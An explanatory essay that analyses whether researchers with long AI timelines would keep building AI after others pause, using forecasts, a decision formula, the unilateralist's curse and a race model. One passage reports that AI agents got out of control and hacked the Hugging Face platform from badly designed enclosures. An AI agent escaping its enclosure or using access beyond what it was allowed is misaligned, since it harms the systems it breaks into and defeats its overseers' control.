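# Whether researchers who think advanced AI is far away would keep working after others stop

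## Timelines, pauses and the question of who carries on

Some researchers and developers expect artificial intelligence to match or exceed people at most intellectual work before 2030, while others expect this after 2050. The disagreement matters for any proposal to halt or slow AI development, because people who think such systems are decades away may see little point in stopping, even after everyone who expects them soon has stopped.

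Suppose ten groups have the staff, money and computers to work on advanced AI. Six of them expect it within five years, worry about what it will do, and stop. The other four think it is twenty or thirty years away. They see no danger in what they are building, and they could take over the six groups' customers and unfinished research and hire many of their engineers, who are now looking for work. The stop could last if the four join it, but otherwise they may build the same technology somewhat later. Whether such groups would carry on became a practical question in 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

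### Terms

The ten groups disagree about advanced AI, which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Many writers prefer the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI or superintelligence, and define each in different ways. A person's timeline is their belief about when advanced AI will arrive, and most people give it as the year by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived. A short timeline puts advanced AI within about five years, and a long timeline puts it more than about fifteen years away.

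"Slowing down AI" can mean several things. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, includes slower progress overall, for example from reduced funding, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting whole categories of work until people can be confident they are safe. A pause halts a defined kind of AI development, such as training more capable models, while pacing slows the improvement of AI capabilities without halting it. Amodei wants pacing and considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has made one small promise to pace its work. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens this to braking from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near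 a precipice.

Anthropic made its promise without waiting for anyone else. A unilateral pause works the same way, with one developer or country halting whatever the others do. A conditional pause starts or continues only if others also pause. The forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues want a pause that starts out unilateral and becomes conditional. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that they would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as they safely could if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. In the example, the four groups can carry on and have the field to themselves if the six have stopped for good, but if the six will start again unless everyone joins, carrying on puts the four back in a race against stronger competitors.

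Pauses also differ in how they end. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a conversation with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause". He thinks "pause" implies that development resumes automatically, whereas under a moratorium society would first have to find a compelling case for lifting the ban.

### Three separate beliefs

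Someone may refuse to join a pause because they think that advanced AI is far away, that it will be harmless whenever it comes, or that the work they are being asked to stop doesn't lead to it. These are separate beliefs about timing, danger and technical route, but people often confuse them.

How soon people expect advanced AI doesn't determine how dangerous they think it will be. Ord's median estimate is 2038, a middling timeline, and he still wants a moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. A theorist might put her median at 2075 because she thinks several basic ideas about intelligence are still missing, yet want strict rules today because she expects a catastrophe whenever those ideas are found and doubts that fifty years is enough time to prepare. The founder of a software company, by contrast, might be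 sure that advanced AI is two years away and that it will be an obedient and very profitable tool.

When a researcher expects advanced AI is a separate question from how she expects it to be built. An engineer might think that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, will never become advanced AI, but that her own design could get there in five years. Although her timeline is short, she would see a ban on training larger language models as irrelevant to her, and she might even welcome it because it would free up chips and staff.

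How advanced AI is built can also change how dangerous it is, even if it arrives on the same date. Current models do much of their reasoning in readable language, so researchers can more or less read their thoughts. Ord considers this an extraordinary piece of luck for safety. He thinks research that gave up this readability for more capability could be among the most harmful ever conducted.

Evidence of fast progress might persuade a group to stop if it kept working only because it thought advanced AI was far away. The same evidence would not persuade a group that expects advanced AI to be harmless, and might lead that group to work faster.

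### A timeline is a probability distribution

A careful forecaster spreads probability over all the years in which advanced AI might arrive, rather than picking one, and often reserves some for the possibility that it never does. If F(t) is the probability that advanced AI has arrived by year t, the median is the year F reaches 50%, and the 80% interval runs from the year F passes 10% to the year it passes 90%.

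Most such distributions have an early peak and a long tail to the right. Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030 and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, so quoting only the median leaves out nearly all of this information.

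A median forecast can hide the chance of early arrival, which matters most for a pause. Ord's 80% interval in that essay ran from three years to a hundred, with a median of 2038, so he gave transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years. A colleague might also say 2038 but be confident that the necessary chip factories and power stations will take about that long to build, and give an 80% interval of 2034 to 2042. If her distribution is a bell curve, her chance of arrival within three years is about 0.2%. The two would give the same answer in a survey of medians alone, even though Ord would think it about fifty times as likely that a pause is needed right away. Kokotajlo, whose median is eight years earlier, is much closer to Ord on this point, since his distribution implied a 28% chance of arrival before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029.

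Timelines are also hard to compare because some people forecast what will happen, including any slowdown they expect, while others forecast what would happen if nobody slowed down. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been unclear about this, and they now forecast only the case in which development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments to intervene could name a later year than theirs without disagreeing about the technology.

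### The spread in late 2026

The shortest timelines come from the heads of the leading companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that it had become a marketing term. Australian specialists disputed Brockman's claim that the AGI era had begun (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that he expected human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). In June he had said three to five (澎湃新闻, 2026,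 *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*). Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January that powerful AI could be one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". These executives see unreleased models before anyone else does, but they also have products to sell.

Independent forecasters are more spread out. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead track a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up engineers. In August, Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI doubled engineers' speed, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about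 21 months, and points to spring 2028. Halstead was more cautious, giving a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who works for the US government, wrote in March that timelines of one to four years fit existing trends, and Wiblin (2026) agreed in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Towards the later end of the range, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

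Larger panels give later dates still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. Because these years leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' overall 50% point is later than 2050. Part of the gap between the panel and the companies comes from the definition of AGI. The panel's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no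 more than five times the cost of a human. But definitions can't account for all of the gap. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier round, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts, on many different questions, fell far short of company leaders' predictions. About half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

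### Why many timelines have shortened

The meaning of "long timelines" has changed. Ord recounts in his essay for Forethought that before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years, while people with short timelines expected it in ten or twenty. By early 2026, many firm believers in long timelines were also saying ten or twenty years.

Much of the latest shift goes back to the end of 2025, when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, became good enough for programmers to hand over real projects. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade, but Wiblin describes how Karpathy reversed himself within two months. The evaluation group METR also found that progress had sped up. It estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete half the time, measured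 in the hours a human professional would need. This length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months afterwards, so its yearly growth rose from roughly threefold to eightfold.

Even forecasters who had allowed for fast progress underestimated it. On a stricter version of the same measure, which requires 80% success, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made a similar prediction in mid-January and by early March judged it clearly too low. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 over about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*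 (2026).

Others moved less, including Wiblin, who shortened his own timeline by about a year and thought this fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely. He traces most of the remaining disagreement to open questions about what comes after coding. Nobody knows how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without human help, or whether current models lack something basic, such as original insight. It is also unclear whether training on work a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, carries over to work it can't. Automated research might still stall for lack of computing power. As an example of messier work, Wiblin points to a Stockholm café whose AI manager hired two baristas and ordered 120 eggs the café had no means of cooking. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Someone who gives this example a lot of weight can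 accept every coding result of 2026 and still think advanced AI is far away.

### Who could carry on

The ten groups in the example all get some ordinary benefit from AI work, meaning what they would gain from it even if advanced AI never arrived, such as revenue, useful products, publications or an interesting problem. In reality, they would differ a good deal in their other motives and in their catch-up time, which is how long a developer that carries on needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

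- Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If one of them carried on alone, it would have little or nothing to catch up.
- Makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run the result. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on one independent index, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Even if such a company stops, the people who already have its models can go on modifying them.
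- Academics mostly lack the computers to train a frontier model. They can still find better methods, and once they publish, every other group on this list can use them.
- New firms on other technical routes may not regard a pause on large language models as applying to them, like the engineer with her own design. Regulators might have trouble spotting them too, if their method needs few chips.
- States can fund laboratories of their own, shield companies from a pause or force one on them. A government's choice may depend less on its own timeline than on what it fears from a rival: one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

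## The view that researchers with long timelines would carry on

Suppose one of the four remaining groups is a university laboratory whose director expects advanced AI in about thirty years. If she joined the six groups that have stopped, her students would lose a year of results, her grants might lapse, and a team that took ten years to build could break up. The pause would prevent one year of work that she thinks has almost no chance of producing anything dangerous.

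She would also expect a much longer pause than the six groups do. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2029 might think a moratorium like the one Ord wants would delay a nearly finished project by a few years. The director thinks several basic ideas are still missing, and she doubts that anyone can show that a machine is safe before knowing how it works. If the ban also covers the search for those ideas, nobody may ever be able to make the case for lifting it. Meanwhile, safety researchers would be studying language models, which in her view will have little in common with advanced AI.

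Many developers could also say that they aren't trying to build advanced AI. Most of the field works on narrower problems, such as transcribing medical notes or getting a robot arm to pick up unfamiliar objects, and this work would go on even if every company that names AGI as its goal closed. But methods developed for narrow problems spread to more general systems. A more efficient way of training a speech model, for example, may also be a more efficient way of training a general one, and a developer can sincerely describe her work as ordinary product development until advanced AI is very close.

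A company's own vocabulary is also a poor guide to whether it is working toward advanced AI. AMI Labs, a Paris company that the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-founded, builds systems that predict how the physical world behaves. Its chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, objects to the term AGI and says the company doesn't chase labels, according to 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026). Yet Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* describes the company's goal as AI that can reason and plan with human-level intelligence, which is close to the definition of advanced AI.

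### A decision rule

The director's reasoning fits into a short formula, which is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a developer decides once a year whether to continue, and continues if

b + h(V − rL) > 0

where b is the ordinary benefit of a year's work, h is the chance, in the developer's own opinion, that the year's work brings advanced AI, V is the value of being first to build it, r is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, and L is the cost of that catastrophe.

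The yearly chance h multiplies both the prize of enormous wealth and the expected loss from extinction. Someone who puts h at one in a thousand counts only a thousandth of each, but she still counts all of the ordinary benefit b. If her timeline is long enough, her decision depends mainly on b.

If the chance h is the same every year, it can be calculated from a timeline. When the 50% date is T years away, (1 − h)^T = 1/2, so h = 1 − (1/2)^(1/T). Three hypothetical developers have 50% dates 5, 20 and 50 years away and agree about everything else, with b at 1, V at 100, L at 1,200 and r at 10%. The bracket V − rL is −20, so all three expect advanced AI to do more harm than good.

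| 50% date | Yearly chance of advanced AI (h) | Yearly risk of catastrophe | b + h(V − rL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years away | 12.9% | 1.3% | −1.6 |
| 20 years away | 3.4% | 0.34% | +0.3 |
| 50 years away | 1.4% | 0.14% | +0.7 |

With these numbers, a developer stops when h is above 5%, which means a year's work carries more than a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. An h of 5% corresponds to a 50% date about thirteen and a half years away. Only the first developer stops, although all three think advanced AI is equally dangerous.

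Beliefs about danger can easily reverse this. If the limit stays at 0.5% but r rises to 40%, the third developer's yearly risk is 0.55%, so she stops even though she expects advanced AI in fifty years. The first developer carries on if r is 3%, because his yearly risk is then 0.39%. Once r falls below V/L, about 8% in the example, the bracket becomes positive and a short timeline is a reason to hurry, as models of races for a near prize assume.

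The result is just as sensitive to L. If the three developers thought a catastrophe twice as bad, with L at 2,400, each would stop if h were above 0.7%, so all three would stop. Ord may want a moratorium despite his middling timeline because he counts the loss in billions of lives. He gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years, or about 3.5% a year, which is under the 5% limit. A developer who counts only her own losses would use a far smaller L and carry on almost regardless of her timeline.

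The assumption of a constant yearly chance also matters. Someone who thinks basic ideas are missing would put next year's chance close to zero and most of the probability decades later, which makes the case for carrying on now even stronger. But if the chance is constant, the second and third developers never stop, because their calculation gives the same result every year. If they keep going until advanced AI arrives, they run the full 10% risk of catastrophe, as the first developer would have. Deciding one year at a time makes the risk look small but doesn't reduce the total. The director could answer that she will see the signs in time and stop then, so much depends on whether she would recognise them.

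The table also gives each developer the whole yearly chance, as if nobody else were working on AI. One of ten equal groups might count only a tenth of that chance as its own. The first developer would then put the risk from his own work at 0.13% a year, and even he would carry on. If all ten groups shared his timeline and reasoned this way, together they would run a 1.3% yearly risk that each would have refused to run alone.

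### What changes when the others stop

Many customers of the groups that stop could switch quickly, according to Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the French institute Inria. He argued in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), that most companies would rather run AI themselves than pay Anthropic or OpenAI, and that they now can, using Chinese open-weight models. Chips and office space would probably become cheaper, and engineers easier to hire.

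All of this raises b for the groups that remain. If b doubles from 1 to 2, developers in the example stop only when h is above 10% a year, and the dividing line moves from thirteen and a half years to about six and a half. A group with a ten-year timeline would have stopped when b was 1, but now carries on. So the first few groups to stop may make it harder for the next few to do the same. The remaining groups also have a better chance of being first, although that matters little to people who think the prize is decades away.

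Some of these gains may be smaller than they look. Engineers who left a paused company because they feared the technology are unlikely to take the same job elsewhere, so most new recruits would be people who lost their jobs but did not share that fear. If the six groups' pause is conditional, customers and staff may also return once it ends.

Those who carry on would also have less published work to build on. Open publication used to spread new methods quickly. In a dialogue with Manyika about openness in science, LeCun recalls that when neural networks revived some fifteen years ago, others adopted the technique within eighteen months of the first papers. A small laboratory that depends on such papers would slow down if the people who write them stopped. It would lose less if only the frontier developers stopped, since they keep many of their best methods secret anyway. But with fewer results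 coming out, advanced AI would look further away, which would give everyone still working more reason to think their own work safe.

### The unilateralist's curse

One group's mistake can decide the matter even if nearly everyone judges it correctly. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen conclude that this would be a bad idea, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone. The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of several actors can take a step alone, the one with the most favourable view of it decides for all.

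In their mathematical model, each of N agents estimates what a step is worth to everybody and takes it if the estimate is positive. An estimate is the true value v plus a random error, and F(x) is the chance that the error is below x. If the step is harmful, so that v is negative, a single agent wrongly approves of it with probability 1 − F(−v). The probability that at least one of the N agents does so is

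1 − F(−v)^N

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent takes the harmful step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes it rises to about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. Similarly, the highest bidder at an auction is often the person who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

Carrying on with AI development while others pause is a step of this kind. A long timeline or a low estimate of the danger makes it look more attractive, so whoever carries on is likely to be unusual in at least one of these respects. In the model, no agent is selfish, and the agents are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic. Real developers also have revenue and careers to think about, which makes it even more likely that somebody carries on.

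Bostrom and colleagues describe a reverse form of the same problem, in which one party can block a common effort by refusing to join. In their example from Norse myth, the god Baldr can return from the dead if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. A single refusal could likewise spoil a pause that needs everyone to take part.

None of this proves that a pause is a good idea. If the director is right that next year's work is harmless and useful, it is good that somebody carries on.

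Still, the director has a reason to doubt herself under this model. Bostrom and colleagues point out that an agent's decision to act matters only if everybody else has declined. Before acting, an agent should therefore assume that its estimate is the most favourable, and ask what the step is probably worth in that case. In one version of the model, where good and bad steps are equally common, two agents get the best results if each acts only on an estimate above 0.54, and the threshold rises to 1 with four agents. By the same logic, the director should become less confident that her work is harmless when she sees six other groups stop.

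How far confidence should fall depends on whether the six groups decided independently. Jordan says young employees of the AI companies live in a world, centred on Silicon Valley and Berkeley, where talk of superintelligence is common. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun complains of a "monoculture" in which every laboratory hires the same engineers and chases the same benchmarks. If they are right, the six decisions may provide little more evidence than one. The four groups that carry on may be no more independent of each other, because people who sell AI products or have staked their reputations on another design also share reasons for optimism.

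### The chance that at least one carries on

If each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of carrying on, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. For that chance to fall to 10%, each group's chance would have to be about 1%.

But groups watch each other and read the same news. Suppose all ten respond identically to a single event, such as a government order or a frightening accident. Then either all of them carry on or none do, and the chance that at least one carries on is 10%. A weaker link reduces the chance by less. If each group's chance of carrying on is 1% when the public mood is cautious and 19% when it is relaxed, and the two moods are equally likely, each group's average chance is still 10%, and the chance that at least one carries on is 49%.

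Dependence between the groups' decisions can also raise the figure. Suppose exactly one group always stays to serve the empty market, and each of the ten is equally likely to be that group. Each still has a 10% chance of carrying on, but at least one is certain to. The 65% is therefore one point in a range from 10% to 100%. An order that binds everyone moves the figure towards 10%, while competition for abandoned customers moves it towards 100%.

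The ten groups are also unlikely to be equally tempted. If nine have a 1% chance of carrying on and the tenth has a 91% chance, the average is again 10%, but the chance that at least one carries on is 92% if they decide independently. This is probably more realistic than ten mildly tempted groups, because some prominent people in the field have already said that they see no reason to slow down. However, in all these calculations "at least one" could mean a single small laboratory, which might not get very far.

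### Who leaves and who stays

Individual researchers can stop as well, and those who do tend to be the most worried. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of whom put the chance of catastrophe at 30% while the other 80 put it at 5%. The average is 10%. If 15 of the worried researchers resign, the average falls to about 6.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. When managers next ask the staff about a risky project, they will hear fewer objections. The same selection happens between groups, because once the six most worried groups have stopped, only the four that were least worried to begin with remain.

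Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026 looks like an example. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote in a widely shared post that employees of the two companies "earnestly believe [AI] could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Jordan thinks that people who resign like this give up less money than they claim, because they already have their stock options. If so, leaving costs employees the least at the most successful companies, and the selection effect may be strongest there.

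If Coxon is right about his former colleagues, though, many very worried people have stayed. Forlini also cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could do serious harm. Those who stay may hope to make the technology safer from the inside, or expect that someone less careful would replace them. The selection effect follows from arithmetic, but these reports suggest that it was far from complete in 2026.

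LeCun, who doubts language models, also left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to work on a different kind of AI. Researchers who share his doubts have a reason to join him or others like him, so some of those with the longest timelines may gather in companies that a pause on language models wouldn't cover.

### Yann LeCun's position

LeCun is probably the best-known opponent of a slowdown who thinks advanced AI is a long way off. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both deeply concerned about the risks of AI. His new company's first funding round was unusually large, at €890 million according to *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026).

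His main technical claim is that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. In Seoul on 12 October, he argued that predicting the next word works well for orderly material like code and mathematics, but that most real-world information is much less predictable. As evidence, he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car drives itself under all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). At the end of November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported him still arguing that training on text alone would never be enough.

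AMI Labs is working on world models instead. A world model predicts what will happen next from the present state of the world and an action the system is considering, so the system can compare several actions before choosing one. LeCun and Randall Balestriero released a study on 29 October in which they claim that a small model trained on suitable data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). The first uses are likely to be industrial. Quentin Garrido, a researcher at the company, proposed in October that factory robots combine a world model with a faster system for choosing movements, and cited research in which robots completed 70% of their tasks (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*).

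LeCun's timeline is long but vague. Asked in February 2026 about the arrival of superintelligence, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, 2026). At the same event he said human-level AI could come within the lifetimes of younger generations (Deepali, *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit*, 2026). In April he said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). None of these statements gives a date by which he thinks the odds reach 50%. They rule out a short timeline but fit a median anywhere from the late 2030s to well past 2050.

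The belief that advanced AI is far away plays a fairly small part in LeCun's case against slowing down. When he rejected the idea in Seoul, he said that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. But his other reasons would apply equally if advanced AI were two years away. He said that developers can adjust language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. He also said that AI improves gradually in many areas, so no system will suddenly appear and take over (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

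LeCun's October interview with Forlini was almost entirely about danger. LeCun, who thinks Amodei is "deluded", said he wasn't worried "at all" that AI would wipe out humanity. He had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents had got out of control. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. LeCun blamed the engineers for putting the agents in badly designed enclosures and called the incidents "totally preventable".

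Because he favours world models over language models, he might welcome a ban on training larger language models, but a ban on all work towards human-level AI would shut down his main project. He also thinks his approach is safer, since an agent that can't foresee the results of its actions might be dangerous, as he said at Brown. Even if he came to share some of Amodei's worries, he could see them as a reason to work faster on world models. Google DeepMind is also studying world models, according to 商傳媒.

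In the decision rule, LeCun's r is close to zero, so the bracket V − rL is positive and he would carry on whatever his timeline was. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejects the warnings, though he and LeCun disagree about timing by perhaps decades. Huang expects AGI in about five years, according to 商傳媒, and puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, as quoted by Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

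LeCun therefore differs from the laboratory director, who would stop if she became convinced that advanced AI was near. To change his mind, someone would have to show him that an AI system could escape human control despite good engineering, and he has already attributed the summer's most serious incident to bad engineering.

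## The view that long timelines make restraint easier

The laboratory director who would not stop all her work for a year might still accept a ban on a small part of it. She expects advanced AI in about thirty years, so as far as she can tell nobody is about to win a race for it, and few salaries or share prices depend on it yet. She would give up very little by signing a ban on only the most dangerous systems, because she thinks nobody can build them yet and her students could go on with their speech models and robot arms.

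In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed a ban meant to be this narrow. Its statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents this as a call for controllable AI tools in fields like health and energy, rather than for slower AI development. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the statement's loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development during those years.

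### What a narrow ban costs

In the decision rule, a full pause takes away all of the ordinary benefit b. Suppose a narrow ban takes away only a share k of it, and also removes the developer's yearly chance h of bringing about advanced AI. Accepting the ban then costs the developer

kb + h(V − rL)

a year, and she gains by accepting if the total is negative. Keep b at 1, V at 100, L at 1,200 and r at 10%. The developer whose 50% date is fifty years away would then accept a ban that took up to 28% of her ordinary benefit. The developer with a twenty-year timeline would accept one that took up to 68%.

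A long timeline shrinks the second term of this sum but not the first. The ban is therefore a small sacrifice only if it leaves most ordinary benefits untouched. For a company that sells medical transcription, k might be close to zero. For LeCun's company, it would be close to 1 if the ban covered all work towards human-level AI.

The expected prize, hV, also has to be small enough to ignore. A sceptic who sees no danger sets r to zero, so she loses kb + hV under the ban. With a fifty-year timeline, hV is 1.4, which is more than a year's ordinary benefit. It falls to 0.14 if she counts only her own share among ten equal groups, and almost to zero if she puts next year's chance near zero. So the argument that sceptics give up little works better for people who are confident that nothing will happen soon than for people who spread their probability evenly over a century.

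If k is zero, the timeline affects how much the developer stands to gain or lose, but not whether the ban is worth accepting. That depends on the sign of V − rL, and therefore on the danger.

### Where the ban would begin

Whether k can be small depends on how a law would identify the banned systems. The podcast host Shapira held a debate about this, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, in November 2025. Tegmark is an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

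Ball argued that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems that people want. He expected that by about 2030 an AI would have largely solved mathematics, sped up AI research and surpassed every human at coding and legal reasoning, without being dangerous in the way Tegmark feared, and that many definitions would cover it. He added that researchers can't find out whether such a system is safe without building large parts of it, so a ban would give some officially approved group a monopoly.

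The campaign's wording supports his point about definitions. The statement refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the Future of Life Institute's announcement uses "most". An AI could reach the "most" threshold years before the "essentially all" one, and a ban that began at the lower threshold would rule out a much larger number of profitable products.

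Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. Companies would have to convince independent experts that a powerful system met safety standards, as drug companies do before they sell a medicine. He thought ordinary liability rules could still cover tools such as protein-folding software and self-driving cars, and he wanted the standards whether superintelligence was three years away or ten. This avoids the problem of definition, but it would put some of the burden on every developer of powerful general systems, including those with no interest in superintelligence. Ball also expected industries threatened by AI to use the new regulator to block it. A sceptic who agrees with him would put k well above zero, even if the law's text looked narrow.

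### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how the length of a race affects the temptation to ignore safety. Teams need W rounds of development to win a prize B, and in each round they share an income b from the products they have built so far. B corresponds roughly to V in the decision rule, and b to the ordinary benefit.

A safe team pays a cost c each round. An unsafe team pays nothing and works s times as fast, which brings it a larger share of the income and gets it to the prize first. But a team that always ignores safety has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round, others may also find out about the unsafe work, and then the team earns nothing for that round.

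In the main example, c is 1, b is 4, s is 1.5 and B is 10,000. Two safe teams each make 1 a round, which is half of 4, minus 1. If a safe team meets an unsafe one that nobody catches, the safe team makes 0.6 a round, while the unsafe team makes 2.4 and takes the whole prize. A population of 100 simulated teams plays this game in pairs. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

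In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round and the income hardly matters. If all teams are unsafe they get to the prize s times as fast, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. They would all do better by being safe if (1 − p)s is below 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

or a disaster risk above 33%. But safe behaviour spreads through the population only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

or above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams end up cutting corners even though they would all be better off if none of them did. With five teams in each race the upper limit rises to 94%, and the same formula gives 98% for ten. As with the unilateralist's curse, a larger group is likelier to include one team that cuts corners, and here that team wins.

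In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so it barely affects the calculation. If unsafe teams get caught half the time, safe behaviour spreads whatever the risk of disaster. This is good evidence, at least within the model, that long timelines make restraint easier, because a team that can't win soon has more reason to protect its steady income.

Much of the effect comes from monitoring, though. If nobody ever catches unsafe teams, the risk of disaster must be above 64% before teams that are always safe can spread, which is not much lower than the 78% in the short race. Teams that copy their rivals spread once the risk is above 25%. That is encouraging for conditional pauses, as long as the participants can see what the others are doing.

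Other results weaken the view. When unsafe teams are caught half the time in a long race, each team earns 1 a round if all teams are safe and 1.5 × (1 − p) if all are unsafe, where p is the risk of disaster. If p is below a third, every team earns more when they all take the risk, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking. The director could use this result to defend her work. The model also favours safety less if a disaster ruins the safe teams too, as an AI catastrophe would, because being careful then protects a team less. Without monitoring, the 64% threshold rises to 74%.

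Safe behaviour in the model is also very different from a pause, because a safe team keeps developing, keeps its share of the income and can still win the prize. The long-race result is therefore relevant to a narrow ban or a safety rule, but has little to do with a halt that would close the director's laboratory. Every team also faces the same W, so the model doesn't cover a race in which some teams think the prize is near and others think it is far away.

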